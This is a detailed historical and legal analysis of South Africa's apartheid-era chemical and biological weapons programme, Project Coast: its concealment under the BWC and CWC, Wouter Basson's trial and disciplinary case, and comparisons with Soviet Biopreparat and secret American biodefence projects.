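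On 11 April 1994 the American ambassador, Princeton Lyman, and the British High Commissioner, Anthony Reeve, delivered a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, to President De Klerk. According to Burgess and Purkitt, they made four demands:

- South Africa should brief American and British experts on the programme.
- It should destroy all its chemical and biological weapon systems and records, including the optical disks.
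- It should investigate abuses and report on them.
- It should inform Nelson Mandela, who became president the following month.

The second and third demands were hard to reconcile, because investigators would need the records. Lyman, the State Department and the CIA most wanted to stop the knowledge from spreading, while officials of the National Security Council, which advises the American president, most wanted South Africa to punish the people responsible for using the weapons. Lyman's priority prevailed, although the démarche still called for convictions.

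De Klerk's government answered within two weeks, just before the election. It said that a defensive programme had been justified, that the data were a "national asset" and that it would not destroy them. Calling the programme defensive let the government justify both the original work and keeping the records. Knobel and other officials thought the Americans and British were relying on questionable evidence, some of it from the press.

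Mandela's government let the foreign experts in. Knobel, Basson and others briefed them over three days, gave them a large file and showed them around RRL, which was doing commercial work by then. The visitors, like the SADF's own auditors, had to rely partly on what Basson told them. Knobel briefed Mandela on 18 August 1994.

The new government was less willing to make a public admission. Lyman told Gould that the Americans and British had wanted South Africa to be frank in international forums about the programme's offensive side, but that South African officials were "adamantly opposed". The officials argued that any offensive use had been unauthorised and contrary to policy. The Americans and British delivered another démarche in January 1995, when Basson's travels were the most difficult issue.

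### Libya and the sale of secrets

The Americans and British worried about Basson's contacts with Libya because he could have taught its government what Project Coast's scientists had learned. They also feared that other countries would recruit those scientists. In 1995 they urged South Africa to rehire Basson so that the military could control him, because they thought he was more dangerous as a private consultant.

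Basson visited Libya five times between October 1993 and October 1995 on behalf of the state transport company Transnet, according to Burgess and Purkitt. Gould says he worked as a consultant on a railway and on hospitals. Two business associates, Sol Pienaar and Christopher Marlow, testified that the visits had nothing to do with the military. General Georg Meiring, a former chief of the Defence Force, believed that Basson had given the Libyans some defensive techniques but no secrets. Mangold and a colleague claimed that Libya had originally invited Basson to help with its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Neither Gould nor Burgess and Purkitt present evidence that he sold weapons knowledge.

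Basson's account at his trial was more compromising than his associates'. He explained a group of companies that owned luxury properties and an aircraft by saying he had set them up for Libyan, East German and Russian backers, who also helped him obtain materials. He claimed that the arrangement included exchanging classified military information, and that the SADF's only guideline was that he should get more than he gave. Judge Hartzenberg accepted his version. If it is true, Basson had been trading secrets with Libya, with his superiors' permission, for years before Washington complained. Gould has doubts, because the defence produced no supporting document or witness and investigators found evidence only of later, commercial trips.

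Burgess and Purkitt report that some ANC officials believed other former members of the programme had sold its secrets abroad, but they do not identify any sale.

### How the treaties affected the programme

Some evidence supports Gould's view that the BWC led the managers to structure the programme to escape detection. A private laboratory with real commercial customers was useful for hiding biological work. Knobel also recalled that the minister had forbidden official co-operation with any other country, which meant fewer outsiders might learn about the work.

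Much of this secrecy would probably have existed without the BWC. The SADF disguised Delta G in the same way as RRL, although no treaty in force banned Delta G's products, and the arms embargo alone was reason enough to buy through a company. The BWC more clearly influenced what officers told the country's presidents. They presented RRL's work as prevention and treatment, which the BWC allowed, but openly reported research and production of incapacitating chemicals.

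According to Gould, who cites a chronology by Knobel, the Co-ordinating Management Committee urged Basson to act quickly because secret purchases abroad would be harder once countries had signed the CWC. Knobel probably wrote this chronology in 1993, after the money had gone missing, so he had a reason to make the haste look sensible.

At the end of 1991, Basson began negotiating the purchase of 500 kilograms of methaqualone from Croatia, with Jacomet as broker. By his account, four Croatian officials were involved and none of them trusted the others. He therefore arranged two transfers, one to Jacomet's account in Zagreb to pay the suppliers and another to a Swiss bank as a guarantee. After two suppliers had received their money, the Croatian authorities allegedly froze the account. Basson said he still brought the whole consignment home on 23 December 1992, about three weeks before South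 Africa signed the CWC. The next morning Knobel told Basson that De Klerk had dismissed him.

More than a million dollars remained missing. Basson tried to recover the loss with bonds that he said a Danish intelligence agent had given him, but the bonds were forged and the Swiss police arrested him in 1993. The prosecution argued that he had invented the Croatian story to hide money he had diverted to his own companies, but the court found that he had bought the methaqualone.

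The purchase makes little military sense in either case, because by Knobel's account the drug had already disappointed in tests. If the court was right, the SADF rushed to buy more of it before a treaty made the purchase harder. If the prosecution was right, Basson could use the treaty to justify urgent payments and face few questions. Basson also testified that the BZ he claimed to have bought abroad came from a Hong Kong company in 1992, and that he bought 80 kilograms of cocaine in Peru.

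The plan to conceal CR, a tear gas, is better documented. On 7 January 1993, one week before South Africa signed the CWC, Knobel advised his superiors that the country "should conceal" it from the treaty's inspectors. Gould and Folb say documents confirm an intention to hide CR's production and stockpiling, and to violate the rules on destroying chemical agents. According to Meiring, the SADF kept its CR when it disposed of other agents.

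The CWC allowed South Africa to keep CR for its police, so it had little to lose by declaring the gas if crowd control was its only purpose. It had more reason to conceal military munitions filled with CR, which would have been much harder to justify. The SADF may also have wanted to keep hiding the gas from protesters. South Africa ratified the convention in 1995, and its chemical industry became subject to international inspection in 1997. The 1993 documents prove what officers intended, but they do not prove that South Africa later deceived the inspectors.

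### The declarations under the BWC

Form F of the yearly confidence-building declarations covers members' past offensive and defensive biological programmes. South Africa submitted one in December 1993, under De Klerk, and another in 1995, under Mandela. The table compares Gould's descriptions of the two submissions with the evidence about RRL.

| Subject | 1993 declaration | 1995 declaration | Other evidence |
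|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive work | None | None | RRL prepared poisons and contaminated goods, and its head of research gave them to police and covert operators |
| Defensive work | One programme in 1990 and one in 1992 | One programme from 1987 to 1992 | RRL's laboratories were fully operational from 1985 |
| Stated purpose | Detection, protective clothing and masks | Detection, protection and treatment | Research reports refer to clandestine use |

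The 1995 declaration covered more years and named more organisms, but it still omitted the first years of the programme. It explained work on the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* as preparation against the dangers of genetic engineering. That explanation could be true of Adriaan Botha's vaccine research at RRL, but it does not account for the poisons on the *Verkope* list.

The 1995 declaration also lists yellow fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, both viral diseases, among the agents studied for detection, but RRL's scientists deny doing this work. Gould says RRL had neither the facilities nor the expertise to work with viruses and asks whether another laboratory was involved. The entry may make Pieter Botes's claim that he received yellow fever virus in 1989 somewhat less implausible. But the declaration was inaccurate in other respects, and its drafters could have copied the names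 from a list of threats.

The government blamed the offensive work on unauthorised activities by RRL's scientists. That explanation is hard to accept because the SADF owned and paid for the laboratory, and André Immelman, RRL's head of research, testified that Basson had introduced him to the people who received the poisons. DIRCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, an undated page from South Africa's foreign ministry, lists the military medical service and the Surgeon General's office among the bodies that co-operate on the treaty. Knobel was still Surgeon General in 1995. If those two bodies supplied the information for the declarations, the organisation that had run Project Coast was reporting on its own past work.

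South Africa had not declared an offensive programme when Rappert and Gould published *Biological Weapons Convention* in 2014. They reviewed papers from BWC meetings between 2007 and 2012 and found that delegates had paid little, if any, attention to the omission. Several of the people they interviewed mentioned Russia's declaration as also doubtful.

### Trust without full disclosure

South Africa nevertheless became a leading supporter of a stronger BWC. In the preface to Gould and Folb, Laurie Nathan and Patricia Lewis, who headed the two institutes behind the study, write that "having come clean" about Project Coast gave South Africa's position on disarmament real credibility. Gould later helped to challenge this view in *Verification and Transparency* (Rappert, Tandwa and Gould, 2022), which argues that transparency and truth-telling were not the main reasons other countries trusted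 South Africa's commitment to the treaty.

Nathan and Lewis have a point about disclosure within South Africa. The TRC's hearings and Basson's trial exposed the programme in detail that few governments have matched for their weapons programmes. But in its declarations to other BWC members, South Africa still denied that the programme had been offensive.

If disclosure had won foreign delegates' trust, they should have known what South Africa had disclosed. The people Rappert and Gould interviewed in 2013 estimated that between 1 percent and less than 10 percent of the officials at BWC meetings knew about the programme. These were guesses by a small group, long after the hearings, and diplomats in the 1990s may have been better informed. The Americans and British were, because South Africa had briefed them privately. Those briefings may have helped to reassure the two governments, which had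 both complained, but they cannot explain why other governments trusted South Africa.

Other reasons probably mattered more to most delegations. South Africa had a new government and was constructive in the negotiations. Gould adds that Western countries did not want to damage its delegation's credibility. Some interviewees saw Project Coast as past history, and a delegate who raised it risked being accused of playing politics. One official said Project Coast "wasn't actually an offensive programme" because it was looking for assassination weapons. Rappert and Gould ask whether diplomats kept silent because the victims were South Africans or other Africans, although the BWC makes no exception for a government that poisons its own citizens.

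Nicolas Isla, who compared several countries' declarations in 2006, argued that incomplete disclosure undermines the system and casts doubt on a state's commitment to the treaty. Rappert and Gould agree that South Africa's silence is a problem but fear that publicly shaming the country would make others more cautious about what they declare. Rappert and colleagues' argument fits the evidence better than the preface does, at least for countries that had no private briefings. Those countries were probably right to trust South Africa, because the programme had ended. But a government with a secret programme could also send helpful diplomats to Geneva, and its declaration would be examined no more closely than South Africa's was.

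## Closure, exposure and trial

The public learned about Project Coast from events inside South Africa, most of which took place after the programme had closed.

### The 1992 investigations

After De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in 1990, people suspected members of the security forces of stirring up violence to wreck the political negotiations. Judge Richard Goldstone, whom De Klerk appointed to investigate, confirmed that the military and police had secret units operating outside the law, but he did not name Project Coast. De Klerk also asked General Pierre Steyn, a senior SADF officer (not to be confused with Ben Steyn, the later Project Officer), to investigate.

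According to Daily Maverick's *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* (2026), President de Klerk was shocked to learn from Steyn's report "that we might have been involved in assassinations". Steyn and the generals gave him 23 names, including Basson's. De Klerk's surprise about the killings is believable, but he already knew about the incapacitating agents.

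Steyn's report gave De Klerk enough to dismiss Basson but probably not enough to prosecute him. Gould and Folb write that it contained grounds to suspect Basson of drug trafficking and to suspect that poisons had been used for assassination, but nothing to substantiate either suspicion. The Office for Serious Economic Offences investigated the money separately. Its investigation is usually dated to 1992, but the forensic auditor Hennie Bruwer had spent seven years on the accounts when he testified in early 2000, so he probably began around 1993.

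Basson's dismissal took effect on 31 March 1993, but the SADF immediately rehired him for 12 months to finish closing down the project. He therefore helped to dispose of the evidence, even though Steyn's investigation had implicated him.

### The alleged dumping at sea

In January 1993 Eugene Louw, the Minister of Defence, ordered the SADF to stop all work on incapacitants and destroy its stocks, because South Africa was about to sign the CWC. A police officer was to supervise, and the Chief of the Defence Force was to keep samples until the police laboratory had tested them.

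On 29 January Basson told the Co-ordinating Management Committee that an air force plane had dropped the chemicals into the sea off Cape Agulhas, at the southern tip of Africa. The court later saw no reason to doubt his account, but Gould and Folb doubt it.

By Basson's account, the police did not want to be involved, so Commandant De Bruyn of military counter-intelligence supervised instead. Basson told the committee that De Bruyn had taken samples from the drums at random. But according to the certificate of destruction, dated two months later, military intelligence had decided against taking samples because this might attract attention. On the date of the certificate, Basson gave De Bruyn samples of MDMA and cocaine and said they came from the day of the dumping. The police laboratory received its first samples in May and identified MDMA, cocaine, methaqualone and a BZ variant, but its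 tests did not show what had happened to the rest of the material.

Basson also claimed that American satellites had confirmed the flight. Gould and Folb reply that he would not have had access to secret information of that kind, and that no satellite could have seen what was in the drums. In 1997 the head of the air force told the Attorney-General that he had no flight plan or passenger list and did not know who had been on board. The air force head mentioned about 20 blue drums, but the certificate lists 110 drums of several kinds. He may have counted only the plastic ones, since De Bruyn remembered that 18 of those were blue.

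The quantities do not match either. The table compares the certificate with a letter about the military's stocks that Basson wrote and Knobel signed in November 1992.

| Substance | In stock, November 1992 | Certified as dumped, January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone | 500 kg | 1,000 kg |
| BZ or a variant | 1,000 kg | 980 kg |
| Cocaine | 30 kg | 37 kg |
| MDMA | Not listed | 912.5 kg |

The additional methaqualone could be the Croatian consignment, which Basson said he had brought home in December. The MDMA figure almost exactly matches the second of Delta G's two batches, but leaves out the first, of 50 to 70 kilograms. The pharmacist Steven Beukes received the order for his million capsules more than three months after the reported dumping, and police found MDMA in samples of the capsules. Gould and Folb conclude that the SADF had not destroyed all its MDMA. The capsules could have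 come from the first batch, whose destruction nobody had certified.

According to Gould and Folb's chronology, the committee apparently told Basson in November 1992 to hurry his foreign purchases and also moved money so that the destruction could take place on 27 January. If so, the SADF was rushing to buy chemicals that it already planned to destroy. But the entry is dated 31 November, a date that doesn't exist, so it may combine separate decisions.

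The CWC bans members from destroying chemical weapons by dumping them in water. South Africa had signed it 13 days before the reported flight, but the treaty was not yet in force. A year later the committee asked Basson to value the lost stock for its accounts. He put it at 21.8 million rand, about two-thirds of which was for methaqualone.

Even less is known about RRL's bacteria. Gould and Folb know of no record that anyone destroyed them. Mike Odendaal said he gave the culture collection to André Immelman when he left the company and believed Immelman would destroy it. Some of their colleagues thought scientists had taken cultures for their own research. Daily Maverick puts the number of cultures at 600.

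### The research data and formal closure

The project began getting rid of its files several years before it closed. In late 1989 Basson and Knobel asked the Deputy Auditor for permission to destroy documents, arguing that the files took up too much space, were hard to keep secure and were partly out of date. They also disclosed that the front companies already had orders to destroy anything linking them to the SADF. The Deputy Auditor agreed in 1990, the year the SADF began selling the companies.

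In 1993 the committee decided to store all the technical data on optical disks and destroy the paper. Data Images, a company run by Philip Mijburgh, the head of Delta G, did the copying. Knobel said he received 13 disks. After the American and British protest of April 1994, he put them in a small safe inside a larger one. The larger safe needed two keys, one held by the president and the other by Knobel, and Ben Steyn had the key to the small one. In 1995 the president's key passed to Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president.

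These precautions protected the disks from theft but did not ensure that the records on them were complete. Mijburgh told the TRC that the disks contained all of Delta G's research reports, but he could not confirm that they included RRL's. Several RRL scientists had ignored an instruction to hand over their reports. The TRC later criticised Knobel for agreeing to the destruction of documents. It thought he should have kept a full record and restricted access to it.

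The committee formally closed the project at a meeting on 9 January 1995 without settling these matters. According to the minutes, Knobel had not yet contacted the Attorney-General about the destruction of the chemicals, which had supposedly taken place two years earlier.

### The arrest and the trunks

Gould and Folb credit journalists with revealing the programme's existence and details of the companies' privatisation before Basson's arrest. Brummer's 1996 article, for example, reported on the buyers' profits. Sol Pienaar, who travelled to Libya with Basson, said he learned of Basson's military links from the media.

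Much of the rest came to light through a drugs case. Grant Wentzel, a commodities broker who had worked for one of Basson's companies, was short of money and started dealing in Ecstasy. He testified that Basson had supplied the capsules. After the police caught Wentzel, he agreed to wear a recording device to help them trap his supplier. Narcotics officers arrested Basson on 29 January 1997. Basson said the deal concerned AK-47 rifles for Pakistan, and that he had not known a box of wine Wentzel had given him contained Ecstasy. The judge later accepted this account.

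Shortly after the arrest, four trunks of project documents were found at the home of Samuel Bosch, a banker and associate of Basson. Daily Maverick describes three trunks at Basson's own home, but Gould and Folb are the better source because they investigated the programme for the TRC. The trunks contained research reports and financial papers that Basson had told Knobel no longer existed. No inspection or internal control had exposed the full programme. Its most important records were found because nobody had destroyed them and the police were investigating a drug deal.

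In 1997 President Mandela instructed Knobel, Ben Steyn and a senior intelligence official to brief a few TRC members in secret. Later that year the TRC received an amnesty application from Jan Lourens, whose warnings inside the military had brought no action. The application was vague, but it named people and companies and mentioned assassination weapons, which gave the commission grounds for its own investigation. Lourens then gave the names of scientists to the investigators, who conducted more than 40 interviews.

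### The TRC hearing

Mandela's government did not want the hearing to be public. Officials warned the TRC that testimony might help other countries make weapons and that revealing the American and British protests would damage trust. The two sides eventually agreed to withhold technical papers and those about the protests. The TRC could use some other documents without publishing them and release the rest, by far the largest group. When the hearing opened on 8 June 1998, the government asked again for closed sessions, and the TRC refused.

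The intelligence agency also feared that foreign governments would recruit the scientists if their names became known. This fear was reasonable, but secrecy had not prevented such approaches. Some time after 1993, Lourens had introduced Immelman to a group of Syrians interested in chemical and biological warfare. Two of them said they were generals, one serving and one retired. Immelman said nothing came of the meeting, and a former senior agency official told Gould and Folb that the agency had not known about the contact.

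Basson, Mijburgh and Wynand Swanepoel, the former head of RRL, were reluctant to testify because they expected prosecution. Basson challenged the TRC in court, lost, and gave evidence on 31 July. According to Gould and Folb, this was the first time that the managers and scientists of any country's chemical and biological programme had to account for their work in public.

### The trial

Basson's trial began in the Pretoria High Court in October 1999. He was charged mainly with drug offences, fraud against the SADF, and violent crimes, including murder and conspiracy to murder. Gould and Folb count 64 original charges, but most later accounts give 67.

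Judge Hartzenberg soon threw out six of the charges, including one about biological agents in Namibia and others about murders in Mozambique and Swaziland. He ruled that an amnesty proclaimed in Namibia in June 1989 protected South African security force members who had operated there. He also ruled that South African courts could not try crimes committed abroad, even if South Africans had planned them at home. The prosecutor Torie Pretorius argued that the amnesty bound only Namibian courts. The amnesty covered acts that soldiers committed as part of their duties, and he said murder by poison could never be such an act.

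In February 2000 the prosecution asked the judge to withdraw, arguing that he was biased and had prejudged the case, but he refused. He excluded a dossier from a four-day intelligence debriefing of Basson, according to *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable* (2026), a Daily Maverick opinion article by the former member of parliament Wilmot James and two colleagues. He also excluded evidence from Basson's bail proceedings.

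The judge acquitted Basson of 15 charges in June 2001, at first without giving reasons, and of the rest on 11 April 2002. On the drug charges, Basson's lawyers had conceded that the Ecstasy in his car came from the same batch as some found in the office of Johan Koekemoer, the Delta G chemist. But the judge found that Basson had not supplied Wentzel. He also accepted that there was no proof Basson had packed the trunks, which contained small amounts of drugs, or knew their contents.

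The charges of violence mostly failed because the prosecution could not prove Basson's part in the crimes. Scientists testified that they had made assassination weapons, and operators testified that they had received them. Basson denied arranging the deliveries, and the judge believed him. Many witnesses had taken part in the crimes and testified in return for immunity, so they had a motive to blame someone else. Some of their accounts were many years old and inconsistent. The judge said his task was to decide whether the state had proved each charge, not whether Project Coast was morally wrong.

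### How authorised secrecy helped the defence

Bruwer traced project money to two groups of companies, WPW and Wisdom, and concluded that they served Basson's personal interests. In an ordinary fraud trial, payments from an official's employer to companies he owned would be strong evidence against him. But Basson had permission to pose as a rich businessman, and the SADF had given him three false passports to support the disguise. He said he had used the companies to hide the SADF's part in sensitive purchases. The judge accepted this and found that the companies had acted for the SADF.

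Basson also said that most of the documents the state used against him were fabrications. He testified that he had valued David Webster, the American lawyer who managed many of his business interests, for his skill in creating false papers. Webster testified that he had thought the deals were Basson's private business and had not known about Basson's military links. The judge rejected this and found that Webster had knowingly helped the SADF evade sanctions. The secrecy therefore weakened the evidence from both the documents and the people who had handled the money.

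The prosecution asked the judge to call three foreigners who might have tested Basson's story. They were Peter Regli, the former head of Swiss intelligence; Yusaf Murgham, a Libyan contact; and Dieter Dreier, whom Basson described as an East German agent. The judge refused, saying that they would add little and that he had no reason to believe they would tell the truth. Dreier told Swiss journalists that he had never met Basson. The court relied on Basson's word alone for his dealings with all three men.

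The judge saw no case of fraud to answer because nobody in the old army had suspected Basson, according to the journalist Chris McGreal, cited in Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026). This reasoning is weak because the generals had chosen not to learn how Basson spent the money, and because military intelligence was investigating alleged irregularities in the project in 1992.

The acquittal may still have been right. An honest officer with the same orders would have left the same false papers and had few genuine receipts to clear his name. The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so the missing records helped Basson. The project may not have needed so much secrecy to buy its supplies, however. RRL's scientists told Gould and Folb that Basson never brought them any cultures, and Delta G's procurement officer said the company had no trouble buying through normal commercial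 channels.

### Appeals and professional discipline

The state obtained leave to appeal only against the judge's refusal to withdraw. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Appeal refused to order a retrial. In September 2005 the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, ruled that the country's courts could try crimes allegedly committed abroad. James and his colleagues write in Daily Maverick that the court declined to overturn the acquittal. This is compatible with the jurisdiction ruling, which concerned charges that Hartzenberg had thrown out before hearing the evidence. The National Prosecuting Authority later decided that it could not legally prosecute Basson again, so those charges remain untried.

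The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which regulates doctors, considered whether Basson had broken the rules of his profession. It received complaints in about 2000 and began its inquiry in 2007. Basson tried to stop it, and Mail & Guardian's *Court rejects Basson application* (2010) reported one of his defeats. In December 2013 a panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct on four charges:

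- producing drugs and tear gas on a large scale;
- turning CR into a weapon;
- supplying substances to sedate people during abductions;
- giving members of special units cyanide capsules for suicide.

Basson argued that he had acted as a soldier, but the panel held that military orders did not release him from his duties as a doctor. The SADF's authorisation therefore did not help him before the panel, although the criminal court had treated it as a reason to believe his account of the money.

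Basson then challenged the panel. In *Basson v Hugo & others* (2018), the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld his appeal over whether he first had to exhaust an internal remedy. In 2019 the High Court set aside the guilty finding because two panel members belonged to medical associations that had called for his removal from the register. Medical Brief, a health news site, reported that the Constitutional Court dismissed the council's attempt to appeal because it had no reasonable prospects of success.

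The council scheduled a new hearing for 2024, but Basson asked the High Court to stop the proceedings permanently. By then the case had cost the council more than 20 million rand, according to Medical Brief's *After 25 years and R20m, ‘Dr Death’ seeks permanent stay order*. Basson argued that the events were over 40 years old, that no patients were involved and that a court had already acquitted him. Judge Irene de Vos refused his request around the first week of April 2026. Venter reported in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings* that the court found too little evidence that the delay would prejudice him.

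Al-Ahed News' *Apartheid-Era Doctor Loses Bid to Halt Disciplinary Case* adds that the court later refused Basson leave to appeal. The article gives the wrong year for his acquittal, so its claim about the refusal needs confirmation. In October 2026 James and his colleagues wrote that Basson still had his practice and licence. He could lose both if a new panel finds him guilty.

### Victims, records and current controls

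Basson is the only member of the military to have been called to account for Project Coast, according to *Why Project Coast still matters*, an Institute for Security Studies article by Gould and three colleagues. Adriaan Vlok and the four others who pleaded guilty over the attempt to kill Frank Chikane came from the government and the police. Gould and her colleagues also write that many suspected victims' stories have never been told, in some cases because nobody knows their names.

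In April 2026 the Khampepe Commission was investigating why authorities had delayed prosecutions arising from the TRC's work. It was hearing evidence of political interference and of an alleged secret deal between apartheid-era generals and ANC leaders. James and his colleagues blame Mbeki, who was president during Basson's trial, for not giving prosecutors enough resources. They also think he wanted to protect ANC members from scrutiny of their conduct in exile. More lawyers would not have solved the prosecution's problems with witnesses and false documents.

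Many of the papers from the trunks survive and 144 documents are public, so Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026) overstates the loss when it describes the programme's records as "destroyed or missing". But the public still has no reliable record of what happened to RRL's cultures or what the optical disks contain.

The same article reports that South Africa has no statutory body to oversee research that could also serve harmful purposes. Universities regulate themselves, but private, hospital and police laboratories are exempt. RRL, which presented itself as a private contract laboratory, would have been exempt.

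## Two comparisons: Soviet Biopreparat and American biodefence projects

Project Coast combined secrecy, front companies, weak supervision and deliveries of poison to the police, so we cannot tell from its history alone which of these mattered most. The Soviet Union and the United States also claimed peaceful or protective purposes under the BWC for their own programmes. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons behind Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In the late 1990s the United States secretly copied some of the steps in building a biological arsenal, saying that it needed to understand the threat.

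### Biopreparat

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ), soon after signing the BWC. To outsiders it was a state-owned complex that developed vaccines for general use, but Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* says that the military paid for it and used it to develop new types of biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, whereas RRL had about 30 scientists and technicians. Some of its factories could make civilian products in peacetime and switch to weapons if war approached.

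*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history of a 1975 conference on genetic engineering, reports that the Soviet effort to apply that technology to weapons began before the conference, and therefore before the BWC came into force. This was not a defensive programme that gradually went too far. The Soviet leadership may have thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote that "we didn't believe a word" of President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. But Alibek joined the programme only in 1975, so he is a better witness to what its staff believed than to why the leadership started it.

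The cover held even after anthrax leaked from a military installation in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, went to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek confirmed this after he left for the United States in 1992.

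The American and British governments then sent experts to inspect. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, describes visits to four sites in 1993. Three were standby factories whose size suggested weapons production, although some of the equipment could have had civilian uses. The fourth was a research institute with no large production plant and no weapons-filling line. The visitors saw two floors of one of the institute's several dozen buildings. One experienced American nevertheless concluded from the layout of the laboratories that they belonged to an offensive programme. He may have been right, but defectors had already told both governments what to expect, so it is hard to know how much he learned from the layout.

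More intrusive inspections in Iraq left similar doubts. In 1991, United Nations inspectors first visited al-Hakam, a guarded desert site that Iraq called an animal feed factory. Some inspectors thought it made biological weapons, while others interpreted the same signs differently, and they were still arguing in the autumn of 1994. According to Leitenberg, they settled the matter by combining many pieces of evidence, including Iraq's persistent lies and its failure to substantiate its cover story.

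In Russia the inspectors could not see enough to do the same. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, lists what remained unknown, including what had happened to the cultures meant for wartime production and to the work at Ministry of Defence sites. Western experts had been unable to visit those sites, which were still closed to Western scientists in 2004. At the former weapons institutes, Leitenberg found that security officers still did counter-intelligence work and that a government order forbade discussion of the old programme. The US State Department concluded in April 2024 that Russia had an offensive programme, but published few details. Pandora Report (2024), a biodefence newsletter, described satellite images of ten new buildings at the military site Sergiev Posad-6. Several looked like laboratories for extremely dangerous organisms, which a country might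 build for offence or defence.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. Most of what the public knows about them comes from that report, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), and from a book by the same journalists.

Clear Vision began in 1997. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small germ bombs of Soviet design, and it wanted to know how much damage they could do. Its spies could not obtain one, so the agency had Battelle, a research contractor, build a model and test it with harmless substitutes for the germs. Intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

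In Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency investigated whether terrorists or a hostile state could build a germ factory undetected from commercial equipment. The agency built a small one in the Nevada desert and produced harmless bacteria. It also wanted to learn which telltale signs might reveal a real factory to intelligence services.

Jefferson concerned a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified. In 1997 they reported that it resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers and wanted to test its own vaccine against the strain, but Russia never supplied the sample it had promised. The CIA planned to recreate the strain but hesitated, because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning it into a weapon. Leitenberg adds that the army's medical research institute had already refused to repeat the work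 for fear of violating the BWC. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the project.

Enemark writes as if the Americans had made this strain, but on the day of the newspaper report the Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said they had not and that legal reviews were continuing. Leitenberg dates the final approval to mid-October 2001.

### The legal dispute

Clarke set out the government's defence in a briefing published by International Information Programs as *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She said the BWC allowed work that was "purely defensive in nature" and let countries keep small quantities of a known agent to study protection against it. CIA lawyers had likewise approved Clear Vision because its intent was defensive.

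This argument fits Jefferson best, because a small culture for testing a vaccine could count as protective. It fits Clear Vision less well, because the BWC's ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no exception for protection. Enemark points out that this ban refers to what equipment is "designed" to do. A rifle is still designed to fire bullets, he writes, even if someone wants it only for stirring paint. He considers Clear Vision the most likely breach, Bacchus questionable and Jefferson the closest to lawful.

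The missing parts gave the CIA a better argument, since an object that cannot work as a bomb is arguably not a weapon. But according to Enemark, James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, pointed out that a government could then build every component separately and call each one defensive. Still, when journalists described the secret research to Leonard in 2001, he called it "foolish, but not illegal".

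American law may have encouraged the CIA's reading. The statute that implements the treaty does not count delivery systems held for protective purposes as weapons, although the treaty makes no such exception. But a State Department official argued that even a partial model was forbidden. A joint review led by a White House lawyer had cleared the project while it was under way, but officials debated it again after the tests and could not agree.

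The projects also seem to have exceeded the government's own earlier policy. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, permitted research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where necessary to plan defences. Tucker argues in *Biological Threat Assessment* that a 1975 memorandum interpreted this narrowly, because it allowed studies of vulnerability but did not mention creating new pathogens or weapons techniques. David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's medical research institute, told Congress in 1989 that defensive and offensive work might begin with similar laboratory methods but then diverged, since a vaccine developer tries to weaken an organism while a weapons developer tries to strengthen it and find ways to spread it. By this standard, at least Clear Vision and Jefferson included work on the weapons side.

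### What the United States left undeclared

The United States had mentioned none of the three projects in its yearly confidence-building declarations. The omission mattered less for Project Jefferson, because the strain did not yet exist. Leitenberg reports other omissions, including three large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. He thinks the government was relying on the wording of the form, which asked about facilities that devoted "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biological defence.

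According to Tucker, the administration also seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That might explain why they omitted a CIA project, but not why they omitted Bacchus, which a Defense Department agency carried out.

A few weeks earlier, the administration had rejected the draft inspection protocol for the BWC. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied any connection, but complained that the protocol would make it "very hard to do biodefense" and reveal information about American defences.

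Foreign governments said little in public. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes a European official who feared the disclosures would "make it much easier for others to claim" that questionable work was defensive. Some American officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same three things.

### The case for studying threats, and the case against

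A defender needs to know what a vaccine, mask or detector has to work against. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, call research of this kind a critical part of national biodefence. In their view, threat assessments should ideally show policymakers which countermeasures to develop first. The history of Biopreparat supports them, because Western governments had badly underestimated the Soviet Union's secret weapons development. Jefferson also addressed the risk that soldiers were relying on a vaccine that did not work against the Russian strain. Without a sample from Russia, the United States could not test this directly.

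Tucker thinks such research often does more harm than good, particularly when scientists create threats that nobody else is known to have. An adversary may make different technical choices, so the resulting defence may be useless. New organisms and methods can also leak, probably through trusted insiders rather than burglars. A rival that sees only the secret laboratory may start a similar programme, and the rival's defensive research could later become offensive. Alibek's recollection makes this fear plausible. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz also said, in interview remarks that Pandora Report reproduced in 2024, that some influential Russians may sincerely believe the United States is developing biological weapons.

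These objections apply less to Jefferson than to research on imagined threats. In 2004 Gerald Parker, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, said his department would not make organisms more dangerous just to see what might happen, but might have to test a more dangerous organism if "validated information" suggested that somebody else had already made one. This is a sensible rule, but outsiders cannot check whether the department follows it if both the information and the experiment are secret.

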